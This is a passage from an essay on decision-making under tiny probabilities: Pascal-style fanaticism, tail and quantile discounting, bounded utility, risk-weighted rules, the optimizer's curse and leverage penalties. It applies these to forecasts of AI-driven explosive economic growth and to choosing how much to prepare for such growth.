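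One could instead ignore outcomes that are far less likely than the most likely one. This rule always keeps at least one outcome, but it could still exclude fast growth in the second row, where each fast outcome is 1,900 times less likely than ordinary growth. Another version drops the least likely outcomes until their combined probability reaches a limit, but how the outcomes are described still affects which ones are dropped first.

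Isaacs objects that ignoring small probabilities conflicts with dominance, the principle that we should prefer an option that can turn out better and can't turn out worse. If two lottery tickets are identical except that one has a tiny extra chance of a prize, someone who ignores that chance sees no difference between them. Monton would use dominance to break the tie, but Beckstead and Thomas reply that this doesn't help when one option is only almost dominant. For example, suppose the better ticket costs a cent more and has a 50 percent chance of an extra prize, which could be any of 1,000 different sums above $1,000, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 would ignore every one of these sums and buy the cheaper ticket.

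Kosonen also warns in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that the alternatives to fanaticism are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of offers that leave a person worse off for no benefit. For example, a discounter who ignores probabilities below 1 percent might be told that if a coin lands heads, she can pay $1 for a 1.2 percent chance of winning $1 million. She knows she will accept, since 1.2 percent is above her threshold. But before the toss, her chance of winning is only 0.6 percent, so she ignores it and sees only a 50 percent chance of wasting a dollar. She would therefore pay 10 cents to have the offer withdrawn, even though she could turn it down for free.

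A related proposal is to rule out whatever one knows won't happen, rather than whatever falls below a probability threshold, and then maximize expected utility. Pascal could plausibly say he knows that the mugger has no magic powers. It would be much harder to claim to know that growth will stay below 10 percent for the next 25 years, when informed forecasters put the chance of faster growth at around 1 percent.

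### A million negligible contributions

Suppose fast growth might lead to a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people. A million donors can each either save one life for certain or lower the probability of the disaster by one in a billion. The risk is like a draw from a billion tickets, some of which lead to the disaster. Each donor can make a different one of those tickets safe.

| | One donor | A million donors |
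|---|---|---|
| Lives saved for certain by the safe option | 1 | 1 million |
| Reduction in the probability of disaster | 1 in a billion | 0.1 percent |
| Lives saved in expectation by reducing the risk | 8 | 8 million |

A donor with a threshold of one in a million may ignore the disaster and save one life. If everyone does the same, they save a million lives. But together they could have reduced the risk by 0.1 percent, which is a thousand times their threshold, and saved eight times as many lives in expectation. They might still have turned this down as a group, since it has a 99.9 percent chance of changing nothing, but they could not have justified that by saying it was too improbable to consider.

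People who ignore probabilities below a threshold could apply it to a whole group's effect instead of one person's, but they would then have to decide who belongs to the group. It might be this year's donors, everyone who ever works on the problem, or a single household. A larger group makes the same contribution harder to ignore.

The same thing can happen to one person over time. Tarsney cites an argument by Lundgren and Stefánsson that someone who consistently ignores small chances of catastrophe may make a catastrophe nearly inevitable. If each choice carries an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 50 percent after 7,000 choices and above 99 percent after 50,000.

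### Cutting off the best and worst cases

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. We rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignore the same small amount of probability at each end except to break ties, and average the rest. How finely we describe the outcomes no longer matters, because dividing an outcome doesn't change its place in the ranking.

The next table applies this to the 30-year example. It cuts off 1 percent at each end and does not adjust for declining marginal utility.

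| Probability of fast growth | Its share of expected income | Its share after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 87 percent | 85 percent |
| 2 percent | 73 percent | 57 percent |
| 1.1 percent | 59 percent | 12 percent |
| 1 percent | 57 percent | 0 |

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold hardly matters if fast growth has a 5 percent chance, but it gives fast growth no weight if the chance is 1 percent. Near the threshold, a small revision to a forecast can matter more than any change in how good the boom would be. Beckstead and Thomas object that just above the threshold, avoiding a tiny fall in probability becomes infinitely more important than increasing the payoff.

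Tail discounting can also remove a disaster from the calculation while keeping most of the chance of a successful boom. In the earlier choice about pushing ahead with AI, a boom has a 5 percent chance of starting and then carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 2, a planner who maximizes expected utility should hold back. But the overall probability of extinction is 0.5 percent, so cutting 1 percent from each tail removes it. The chance of a successful boom falls from 4.5 to 3.5 percent, and the planner should now push ahead. Tarsney's illustrative cut of 0.01 percent would leave the original choice unchanged.

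For the million donors, such a small cut makes almost no difference. If the disaster has a 5 percent probability, the cut doesn't remove it, so each donor's one-in-a-billion reduction in that probability counts in full. Saving eight lives in expectation is then better than saving one for certain.

A stricter rule, which Tarsney calls quantile discounting, does ignore reductions that small. It orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the two options percentile by percentile. If the long shot is better over only a very narrow range of percentiles and the safe option is better over a wide one, the rule favors the safe option. In the donors' case, saving one life is better over all but one billionth of the range, so under this rule each donor saves the life.

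But this again lets many small losses add up, and it leads to circular preferences like those of the person who accepted a million apparently good trades and ended up where they began. Tarsney credits Cibinel with showing that Nicolausian discounting can avoid fanaticism only by allowing such preferences. The cycles can be very long, though. Someone who ignores only differences below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any cycle with fewer than 10¹⁵ steps, so few people would ever have the chance to exploit one. Tarsney still thinks that avoiding fanaticism this way doesn't justify accepting circular preferences.

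### Putting a ceiling on utility

A ceiling on utility avoids these thresholds. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who maximizes expected utility is reckless if and only if their utility has no ceiling, and timid otherwise.

To see why, let *U* be the ceiling, measured from the outcome in which one gets nothing. A probability *q* of even the best imaginable prize is worth no more than *qU*. If we already have a probability *p* of a payoff with utility *u*, no prize at the lower probability *q* can be better when

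*q*/*p* ≤ *u*/*U*

Once a payoff has reached 99.9 percent of the ceiling, for example, no increase in the payoff can make up for reducing its probability by a thousandth. Payoffs can get as close to the ceiling as we like, so for every reduction in probability, however slight, there is a payoff at which no increase can make up for it, which is what timidity means.

The same formula implies that a long shot can beat a sure thing only if its probability is greater than the sure thing's share of the most that higher income could ever add. At γ = 2, thirty years of ordinary growth provides 45 percent of that maximum. A gamble between a boom and no growth therefore cannot be better than certain ordinary growth if the boom has less than a 45 percent chance.

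Declining marginal utility doesn't cap the value of extra lives, so a cap needs a separate justification. Beckstead and Thomas doubt there is one, since helping a thousand people seems a thousand times as good as helping one to the same extent. One could accept this and still use a capped utility scale for decisions under risk, which amounts to extreme risk aversion about value.

The height of the ceiling would also be hard to choose. Suppose the utility of adding *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + *K*), so that *K* lives take us halfway to the ceiling. If *K* is a million, adding 1,000 lives for certain is better than any chance below about 1 in 1,000 of adding more lives, however many more. That threshold falls to 1 in a billion if *K* is a trillion, and to 1 in 10¹⁷ if *K* is 10²⁰. As Kosonen notes, a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that seem fanatical.

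If value has a ceiling, people must be extremely cautious near it, even when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gamble raises the prize to 10⁸⁰ years but adds one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second outweighs all the extra years, and the first gamble is better.

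### How distant events matter

How close we are to a cap on value depends on what has happened elsewhere, so past lives in Egypt could change which option was better. Beckstead and Thomas apply the objection to global poverty, arguing that it would be implausible to call a great improvement in hundreds of millions of lives trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

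They also show that a ceiling can favor long shots. The people of a future utopia believe that their ancestors lived well too, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. They must choose between an action that helps everyone a little if the past was good and one that helps a few people if it was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and more help adds almost nothing. So the second action can be better, even though it almost certainly does nothing.

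A planner who expects a boom could reason in the same way. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that growth will bring the world close to the ceiling, but her help would add 1,000 times as much utility if it doesn't. Then 91 percent of the expected benefit of her work comes from the unlikely case where growth falls short. A ceiling therefore shifts weight from futures that would be good anyway to those that would go badly.

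This is also why a ceiling doesn't always favour safe options over tiny reductions in extinction risk. Tarsney points out that if a very good future is already likely, a sure improvement will probably add little, because the world will already be near the ceiling. For a rough estimate on the scale above, let *K* be a trillion, and suppose the total number of lives is 10¹¹ if humanity dies out soon and 10¹⁶ if it survives. The table shows how large a reduction in extinction risk must be to beat adding 1,000 lives for certain.

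| Current risk of extinction | With the ceiling | Maximizing the number of lives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 percent | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.01 percent | 1 in 11 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |

A planner with a ceiling is far less willing to take long shots than one without a ceiling when the risk is 50 percent, but slightly more willing when it is 0.01 percent.

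Tarsney considers a version in which utility actually reaches its maximum, so that every outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives counts the same. This comes much closer to satisfying people who reject tiny changes in probability, but it implies that improvements beyond that point don't matter in risky choices, which he finds implausible.

A ceiling also doesn't address threats. Under Weitzman's theorem, for example, unlikely disasters can dominate even if income gains have a ceiling. Preventing that also requires a floor, but people near the floor must then accept risks of much worse outcomes to avoid slight but certain losses. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than extreme caution near a ceiling, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

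### Risk-averse rules

A curved utility function like those described by γ makes people risk-averse, but it rules out fanaticism about gains only if it has a ceiling. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates attitudes to risk from the value of outcomes. In her theory, a chance *p* of an outcome with utility *u*, and otherwise nothing, is worth *r*(*p*) × *u*, where *r*(*p*) is the weight a person gives to a chance *p* of doing better than the worst case.

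If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. This greatly reduces the weight of unlikely outcomes, but if utility has no upper limit, a prize a million times larger makes up for it. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that even extreme risk aversion of this kind doesn't prevent recklessness.

With more outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst one and adds each improvement, weighted by *r* applied to the chance of getting at least that much. If a boom is the best outcome and has a 5 percent chance, it gets a weight of 0.05², or 0.25 percent. In the 30-year example, this reduces the average income used in the decision from 13.6 times today's level to 2.4 times. But for a worker who would lose their livelihood in the boom, the boom is the worst outcome. The outcome without a boom then gets a weight of 0.95², or about 90 percent, which leaves nearly 10 percent for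 the boom. The rule therefore gives fast growth one-twentieth of the weight its probability suggests for people who would gain from it, and almost twice that weight for people who would lose.

Risk aversion can also raise the value of preventing a catastrophe. With the same function, if humanity has a chance *s* of surviving, a small increase *δ* in that chance counts as about 2*sδ*.

| Chance of survival before acting | Weight given to a one-in-a-billion increase |
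|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion billion |
| 10 percent | 0.2 in a billion |
| 50 percent | 1 in a billion |
| 99 percent | 1.98 in a billion |

Risk aversion counts against trying to improve the chances of survival when survival is unlikely, because the attempt is a long shot. If survival is likely, improving its chances is more like buying insurance, and the weight on doing so nearly doubles. This rule would therefore often support giving a fast-growth scenario extra weight on the grounds that it could end in extinction, provided extinction is less likely than not.

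The result is different for a donor who is averse to the risk of making no difference. She would apply *r* to her own effect, so a one-in-a-billion chance of success would count as one in a billion billion, no matter how likely humanity was to survive. Tarsney objects that what ultimately matters is how well things turn out, not how much of that is due to us.

### When cautious rules agree with expected value

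People who disagree about risk can still agree to prefer an option that stochastically dominates the alternative, as in Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument. On its own, a long shot seldom dominates a sure thing, but it can once we include uncertainty about the rest of the world.

This example adds numbers to a general one from Kosonen. Suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10.9 percent chance of creating ten. The gamble creates 1.09 lives in expectation, but a cautious person might still prefer the sure thing. Now suppose a distant planet has a 10.9 percent chance of being empty and a 9.9 percent chance of each population from one to nine, and the gamble succeeds exactly when the planet is empty.

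| Total number of happy lives | Chance with the sure option | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| At least 2 | 89.1 percent | 90.1 percent |
| At least 5 | 59.4 percent | 60.4 percent |
| At least 10 | 9.9 percent | 10.9 percent |

For any total value, the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching it as the alternative does. Any rule that respects stochastic dominance must therefore favour the gamble. These rules include expected utility with a ceiling and tail discounting with its tie-breaks.

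The gamble's success needn't be linked to events elsewhere. Kosonen reports a result of Tarsney's that an option with higher expected value will dominate if there is enough background uncertainty. Suppose the total value of everything else follows a curve whose probability falls exponentially on both sides of its middle, by a factor of about 2.7 for every *b* lives. An independent chance *p* of saving *V* lives then dominates saving one life for certain if

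*p* > (1 − *e*^(−1/*b*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*V*/*b*))

The next table takes *b* to be a billion.

| Lives the long shot could save | Probability needed to save more lives in expectation | Probability needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 630 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | about 1 in 1 billion |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁶ | about 1 in 1 billion |

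When the prize is small compared with the background uncertainty, dominance requires almost exactly the same probability as expected value does. As the prize grows much larger than that uncertainty, the probability dominance requires levels off at around 1/*b*, close to Tarsney's rough threshold.

Each of the million donors, with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people, is almost exactly at that limit. If *b* is 10 billion instead, dominance requires a chance of only about 1 in 5.5 billion, so every donor should work on preventing the disaster. They don't need to form a group or agree about risk. But this conclusion depends on the donors' ignorance about distant events. If historians and astronomers learned enough about those events, each donor could reasonably go back to saving one life. Critics dislike a ceiling on utility because it depends on distant events in much the same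 way.

The shape of the uncertainty matters as well as its size. If it follows a normal curve, a gamble that might achieve nothing never fully dominates a sure gain, however wide the curve is. At very low totals, the probabilities change so steeply that saving one life for certain does more to reduce the chance of ending up at or below a given total than a small chance of saving many lives does. But this may matter only in extremely unlikely cases. With a standard deviation of a billion lives, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 2 million people does worse than saving one person for certain only at totals about 800 standard deviations or more below the average. Someone who refused the gamble for that reason would be basing the decision on a probability far smaller than one in a million.

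The argument relies on uncertainty about lives that nobody can affect, such as those of past generations or on distant planets. A finance ministry that considers only its own citizens' incomes therefore can't use it to justify a long shot. Neither can a donor who cares only about the difference she makes, because those lives are the same whichever option she chooses and so don't affect how her options compare.

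## Can the estimates behind the argument be trusted?

Someone can accept expected-value reasoning, even about unlikely outcomes, and still doubt the growth argument because they distrust its inputs. The probability of fast growth, the gain from preparing and the cost of preparing are all rough estimates. Errors in them don't simply average out, because people pay most attention to the scenarios whose stakes look highest, and some of those stakes look high only because somebody overestimated them.

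### Rival scenarios

Pascal considered only two possibilities, the Christian God and no god. The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible too, and that some might punish Christians or reward honest doubters. If one of those gods exists, someone who bets on Pascal's God could lose everything, and a believer in any of them could use Pascal's argument to support that god instead.

Instead of growing fast, the economy might stagnate, a crash might follow the AI boom, or a war might destroy much of what people have built. The best preparation for one of these outcomes can be the worst for another. *From AI boom to economic bust* (Korea Times, 2026), by an Oxford researcher, predicts that the AI investment bubble will burst and damage retirement savings and consumer confidence. A household that had borrowed to buy AI shares for fear of missing the boom would then be worse off than one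 that had done nothing.

Call the probability of the rival scenario *q*, and the loss it brings to those who prepared for fast growth *L*. The expected value of preparing is then

*pG* − *qL* − (1 − *p* − *q*)*C*

The table uses the earlier figures of a 5 percent chance of fast growth, a gain of 50 and an ordinary cost of 1.

| Probability of the rival | Loss from having prepared | Net value of preparing |
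|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +1.55 |
| 1 percent | 50 | +1.06 |
| 5 percent | 10 | +1.10 |
| 5 percent | 50 | −0.90 |
| 5 percent | −10 (a gain) | +2.10 |

The two scenarios cancel only in the fourth row, because they have equal probabilities and equal stakes. Only the ordinary cost of preparing remains, so it is better not to prepare. In the last row, preparing also helps in the rival scenario, as unemployment insurance would in a slump, so that scenario strengthens the case for preparing.

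The objection that opposite possibilities cancel out works best against claims with no evidence behind them. A mugger who threatens to kill people unless Pascal pays might instead kill them because he pays, and Pascal has no reason to think one more likely than the other. Economists have some evidence about crashes and booms, even if it is poor, so nobody should assume that the two cancel exactly.

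Very large stakes make it hard to judge whether an act's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Suppose an act has a 1.01 in a trillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ future lives and a 1 in a trillion chance of destroying them. It would save 100 lives in expectation. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would destroy 100 lives in expectation, and no one can estimate such probabilities to within 1 percent. A small error matters much less when the probability is 5 percent and the gain is 50 lives.

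### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that even when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate was too high.

In their simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The curse gets worse with more options, and much worse if errors multiply, as they do when someone calculates a value by multiplying several guesses. In the last column of the next table, one standard deviation of error is a factor of ten.

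| Number of equally good options | Average error in the highest estimate | Typical overestimate if errors multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 320 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1,700 times |

A plan with a gain of 50 and a cost of 1 breaks even when fast growth has a probability of about 2 percent. But suppose a donor can estimate gains only to within a factor of ten, and chose this plan from 100 equally good ones because its estimated gain of 50 was the highest. Its real gain would typically be about 0.16, which would raise the break-even probability to 87 percent.

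The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in value, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. If two options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.56 on average. If one option is better by two standard deviations, the average shortfall is 0.21. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their figures, but the correction did not change the finding that the curse weakens as options differ.

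Growth forecasts can have the same problem. Someone who plans around the published model with the fastest growth, because the stakes are highest there, will tend to choose one that overestimates growth. A sceptic who relies on the lowest estimate makes the opposite mistake.

The usual remedy is to move every estimate towards the average for options of its kind, moving the least reliable ones furthest. Statisticians do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used. According to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), its author co-wrote a paper with much the same approach, published a year after Smith and Winkler’s.

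### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied a similar correction to donations. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. To keep a few reviews from counting too much, the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. This method would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

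For charities, the imaginary reviews become a prior, which is what one would expect an action to achieve before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal curves, the best guess is an average of the two, with each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). With a prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate *e* whose error has a standard deviation *d* becomes

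*e* / (1 + *d*²)

An estimate of 100 with an error of 50 therefore becomes 100/(1 + 2,500), or about 0.04.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In the second row and the last two, the error is as large as the estimate, as it might be when a mugger makes a claim up. The adjusted value then falls as the claim grows, so the mugger can no longer win by raising his offer. For a claim of *X* with an error of *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), or just under 1/*X*.

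Karnofsky thinks people who try to be cautious often discount estimates far too little. For example, someone might assume that an estimate of 1 million has a 99.99 percent chance of being worthless, and conclude that the action is still worth at least 100. If the estimate's error is also 1 million, his formula instead values the action at one millionth.

A high estimate needs less discounting when more independent evidence supports it. Combining 25 independent estimates of 100, each with an error of 50, reduces the error to 10 and raises the adjusted value from 0.04 to about 1. The adjusted value would rise much less if all 25 estimates relied on the same doubtful assumption.

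In a post about charitable giving, Coverage Critic (2019) linked Karnofsky's argument to the optimizer's curse and questioned whether this kind of remedy works. The main difficulty is finding a prior. The average rating of beers on BeerAdvocate is known, but nobody has a list of past AI booms or of what donors achieved by preparing for them. Karnofsky admits that he can't usefully put a number on his own prior for charities, and he uses the formula mainly to show why rough estimates shouldn't determine a choice by themselves.

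### How much depends on the tails

The figure of 0.04 depends on the prior having thin tails. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a true value of 100 is practically impossible, so almost any other explanation of the estimate is more likely.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the action belongs to a rarer kind, whose values spread out 100 times as widely. An estimate of 100 is evidence that it does, and raises that chance to 2.2 percent. If the action is of the rarer kind, its adjusted value is 80. Allowing for this unlikely possibility therefore raises the overall value to about 1.8, which is 45 times the original answer.

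The shape of the tail also determines whether the mugger can win by making a bigger claim. Under a Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails, the probability of a value above *V* eventually falls in proportion to 1/*V*. If half of the probability lies between −1 and 1, the adjusted value of a claim of *X* with an error of *X* levels off just below 1 as *X* grows. If the probability fell only in proportion to 1/√*V*, the adjusted value would keep rising with the claim, so the mugger could again win by claiming enough.

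Toby Ord made this objection in the comments under Karnofsky's post. He agreed that people should adjust their estimates, but said that neither a normal nor a log-normal curve is right for Pascal's mugging. He added that even the cost-effectiveness of ordinary health programmes doesn't follow such a curve at the top end, because some programmes save about as much money as they cost. Karnofsky replied that these curves were more reasonable for extreme cases than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on them.

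### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to treat claims about a person's influence as less likely in proportion to how much influence they claim. Suppose a stranger tells you that the lives of *N* people depend on what you do next. If such situations exist, each has one person with the power and *N* people subject to it. A person picked at random therefore has at most about a 1 in *N* chance of being the one with the power, and your initial probability for the stranger's claim should be no higher. Multiplying that probability by *N* lives gives an expected stake of at most about one life, however large *N* is. Others have named this reduction in probability the leverage penalty.

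Evidence can still raise the estimate after the penalty is applied. For the donor who supposedly has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people, the penalty sets the chance at 1 in 8 billion before any evidence. To reach one in a billion, the donor needs evidence that is about eight times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A senior job at a leading AI company might be evidence that strong, but a persuasive essay that millions of people could read probably isn't.

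The penalty hardly matters for a government, because if 300 million people decide together about measures that affect 300 million people, each has on average one person's worth of influence.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a later post on his original story, Yudkowsky describes the main difficulty with tiny starting probabilities, which is that nothing you saw could overcome them. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, for $5, and you give this a probability of less than one in a googolplex. He then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Even if that is a billion trillion times more likely when he is telling the truth, you would still have to consider his claim practically impossible.

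The same difficulty affects claims about humanity's future. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people and today's choices decide whether they exist, then people alive now have unusual influence. The penalty gives that a low prior probability, but astronomers and historians can offer good evidence that we live early in human history and that the planet will last. Someone who applies the penalty has to decide when this evidence is strong enough to outweigh it, and a prior that no evidence could overcome would be a poor guide.

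Hanson's reasoning also depends on counting people. Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of his own life, so the offer affects nobody else. To block it, Hanson would have to count moments of experience instead of people, and it isn't obvious that he should.

### What 30 percent growth would require

Karnofsky's and Hanson's arguments are mostly about how much one person can achieve, and less about whether the world economy will grow quickly. A donor can believe that it will and still doubt that any donation would help.

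Tom Davidson and the economist Benjamin Jones disagree about how wide a prior on growth the historical record supports. Davidson's 2021 report argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so a further rise to 30 percent had some precedent. Jones, who reviewed the report, objects that the ratio depends almost entirely on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would support a rise to 300 percent. If it was zero, the reasoning would support infinite growth. He thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

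Jones also works out what 30 percent annual growth would mean for income per person. Americans today have about 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation. After 25 years at 30 percent, they would be about 700 times richer than they are now, which Jones rounds to 1,000. Incomes would have to multiply in one generation by several times as much as they have through all the inventions in human history so far.

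New inventions would also have to replace old equipment very quickly. With productivity doubling every two and a half years, people would have to scrap airports, factories and skills soon after paying for them, and the owners would try to stop this. Jones notes that most people live in countries that have not managed to make full use of existing technology.

His examples show why automation alone might not be enough. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet the effect on output is small because corn has become so cheap. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may create traffic jams. Someone has to invent a faster way to travel. If an AI's theory needs a larger particle collider to test it, the test has to wait until the collider is built.

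Davidson accepts that the tenfold ratio is sensitive, but responds by imagining two economists in 1600. One suggests that growth might reach 3 percent, since it has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. The other answers that the record supports an increase of only 0.3 percentage points, and that 3 percent would squeeze centuries of progress into a decade. The second economist would have been wrong. Davidson concludes that the strangeness of 30 percent growth is a poor reason to dismiss it, but doesn't claim that the example proves such growth is possible.

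He also argues that much of the increase could come from existing goods. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people consume more than $1 million. Bringing everyone up to that level would multiply output by 100, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. His claim that this wouldn't need much new infrastructure seems too optimistic, since rich people spend heavily on large houses, travel and other people's time, and supplying those to everyone would require enormous amounts of building and labour. His other examples, such as medical advice, teaching and therapy from AI systems, face fewer physical limits.

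Jones calls 30 percent annual growth very unlikely but declines to give a probability. His objections are strongest against decades of such growth, which the most extreme calculations of expected income assume. Five years at 30 percent would make people 3.7 times as rich, a large change that doesn't require matching all of history's progress.

### Models on a knife edge

Explosive growth in economic models often depends on a small difference in one number. The Foundation for American Innovation criticises Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper for this. Once AI can do all human work, output in these models depends on technology and on capital, which now includes AI workers. The number is an exponent, α, that measures how much output rises when capital does. When α is 1, doubling capital doubles output.

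Suppose people reinvest a fixed share of output and capital starts out growing at 10 percent a year.

| α | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 percent | 9.1 percent | 6.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 1.1 | 10 percent | 11.1 percent | 20 percent | 100 percent |

Growth fades if the parameter is 0.9 but becomes infinite in year 100 if it is 1.1, which is impossible in a real economy. After ten years, the two growth rates differ by only 2 percentage points, a gap that ordinary booms and recessions could hide.

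Erdil and Besiroglu argue that α doesn't have to reach 1, because extra AI researchers also produce new ideas. They take an estimate of 0.32 for the return on research, so an α of 0.68 would be enough. The foundation doubts that this return would stay the same if the number of researchers rose far beyond anything in the data. If it fell to 0.2, α would have to be 0.8, and if it fell to zero, α would again have to reach 1. The 0.32 estimate comes from a study that also found that US research productivity halves every 13 years.

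Even past data haven't settled such questions. The foundation quotes the economist David Deming's summary of a dispute about why some countries are richer than others, in which estimates of the share explained by education and skills range from 0 to 100 percent.

Models can also share an omission that comparing more of them won't reveal. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) says that almost all economic studies of AI focus on how much more people could produce, and few ask what they would want the extra output for. Anthropic's extreme scenario combines 15.4 percent growth with 12 percent unemployment. By comparison, the spread of broadband in the late 1990s added about 1 percentage point to US growth.

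Low forecasts are no more reliable than high ones. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model contains nothing specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. If AI differs from earlier automation in ways that matter, a model fitted to earlier automation will miss them. Charles Jones describes his own account of AI and growth as speculative and very likely wrong in many respects.

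Even a small credence in a model that predicts fast growth can give fast growth a probability of a few percent, but that credence needs its own evidence.

### Why the two sides stay apart

An experiment suggests that more discussion may not narrow these differences. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was how likely the world economy is to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The organisers rewarded people for explaining their reasons clearly and for predicting the other group's answers.

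The superforecasters' median forecast fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The AI experts' median began and ended at 25 percent, so the gap grew from fivefold to tenfold. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, they spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to summarise each other's arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge.

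The article, written by someone who has debated explosive growth for years, attributes the continued disagreement to weak arguments. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces growth above 20 percent under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives neither side much reason to change its mind. People fall back on their earlier beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

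Weak evidence can leave the superforecasters and the AI experts far apart. Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if fast growth is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the superforecasters should raise their probability of fast growth from 2.5 to 4.9 percent, and the AI experts should raise theirs from 25 to 40 percent. To reach the experts' original 25 percent, the superforecasters would need evidence that is 13 times as likely if fast growth is coming than if it isn't.

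The newsletter post *AI's phony war?* gives a somewhat different account, in which the divide mostly disappears when both camps have to make forecasts, except where it matters most. This is compatible with the tournament's results, because people can agree about the next few years, as economists and AI experts did in the survey by Karger and colleagues, and still disagree about a rare event many decades away. Moll and Imas, whose doubts concern the next 10 to 15 years, explicitly leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

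Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues against simply dismissing the expectation of very fast change, because many well-informed people share it, including AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. Their agreement is a good reason not to set the probability of such change near zero. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to choose a career in AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who came to the subject by chance.

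The two groups wouldn't always need to agree on the probability before acting. With a gain of 50 and a cost of 1, preparing breaks even at a probability of 2 percent, so the median superforecaster and the median AI expert should both prepare. With a gain of 2, it breaks even at 33 percent, and neither should. They would disagree only about plans whose gain is between 3 and 39 times their cost, and for those plans it might be easier to estimate the gain better than to agree on the probability.

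## Which decisions should a high-growth scenario change?

In most real decisions, people choose how much to prepare as well as whether to prepare. A government worried about job losses can pay for research, set up a small programme or rebuild its whole benefits system. Pascal offered only two options, and adding a third greatly changes how much a growth forecast matters.

### Three options

Suppose the options have these payoffs. The last four columns give the expected value of each at different probabilities of fast growth.

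| Option | If growth is ordinary | If growth is fast | 1 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare cheaply | −1 | +30 | −0.7 | +2.1 | +4.6 | +8.3 |
| Commit heavily | −20 | +100 | −18.8 | −8 | +1.6 | +16 |

By the break-even formula, preparing is better than doing nothing if the probability of fast growth is above 1/31, or about 3 percent. Going from preparing to committing gains another 70 if growth is fast and loses another 19 if it isn't, so committing is better than preparing only if the probability is above 19/89, or about 21 percent. Between those two figures, preparing is best, so someone unsure whether the probability is 5 or 20 percent can choose to prepare without settling the question.

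At 18 percent, committing is better than doing nothing, so someone who compared only those two options might commit and miss a cheaper plan with almost three times the expected value.

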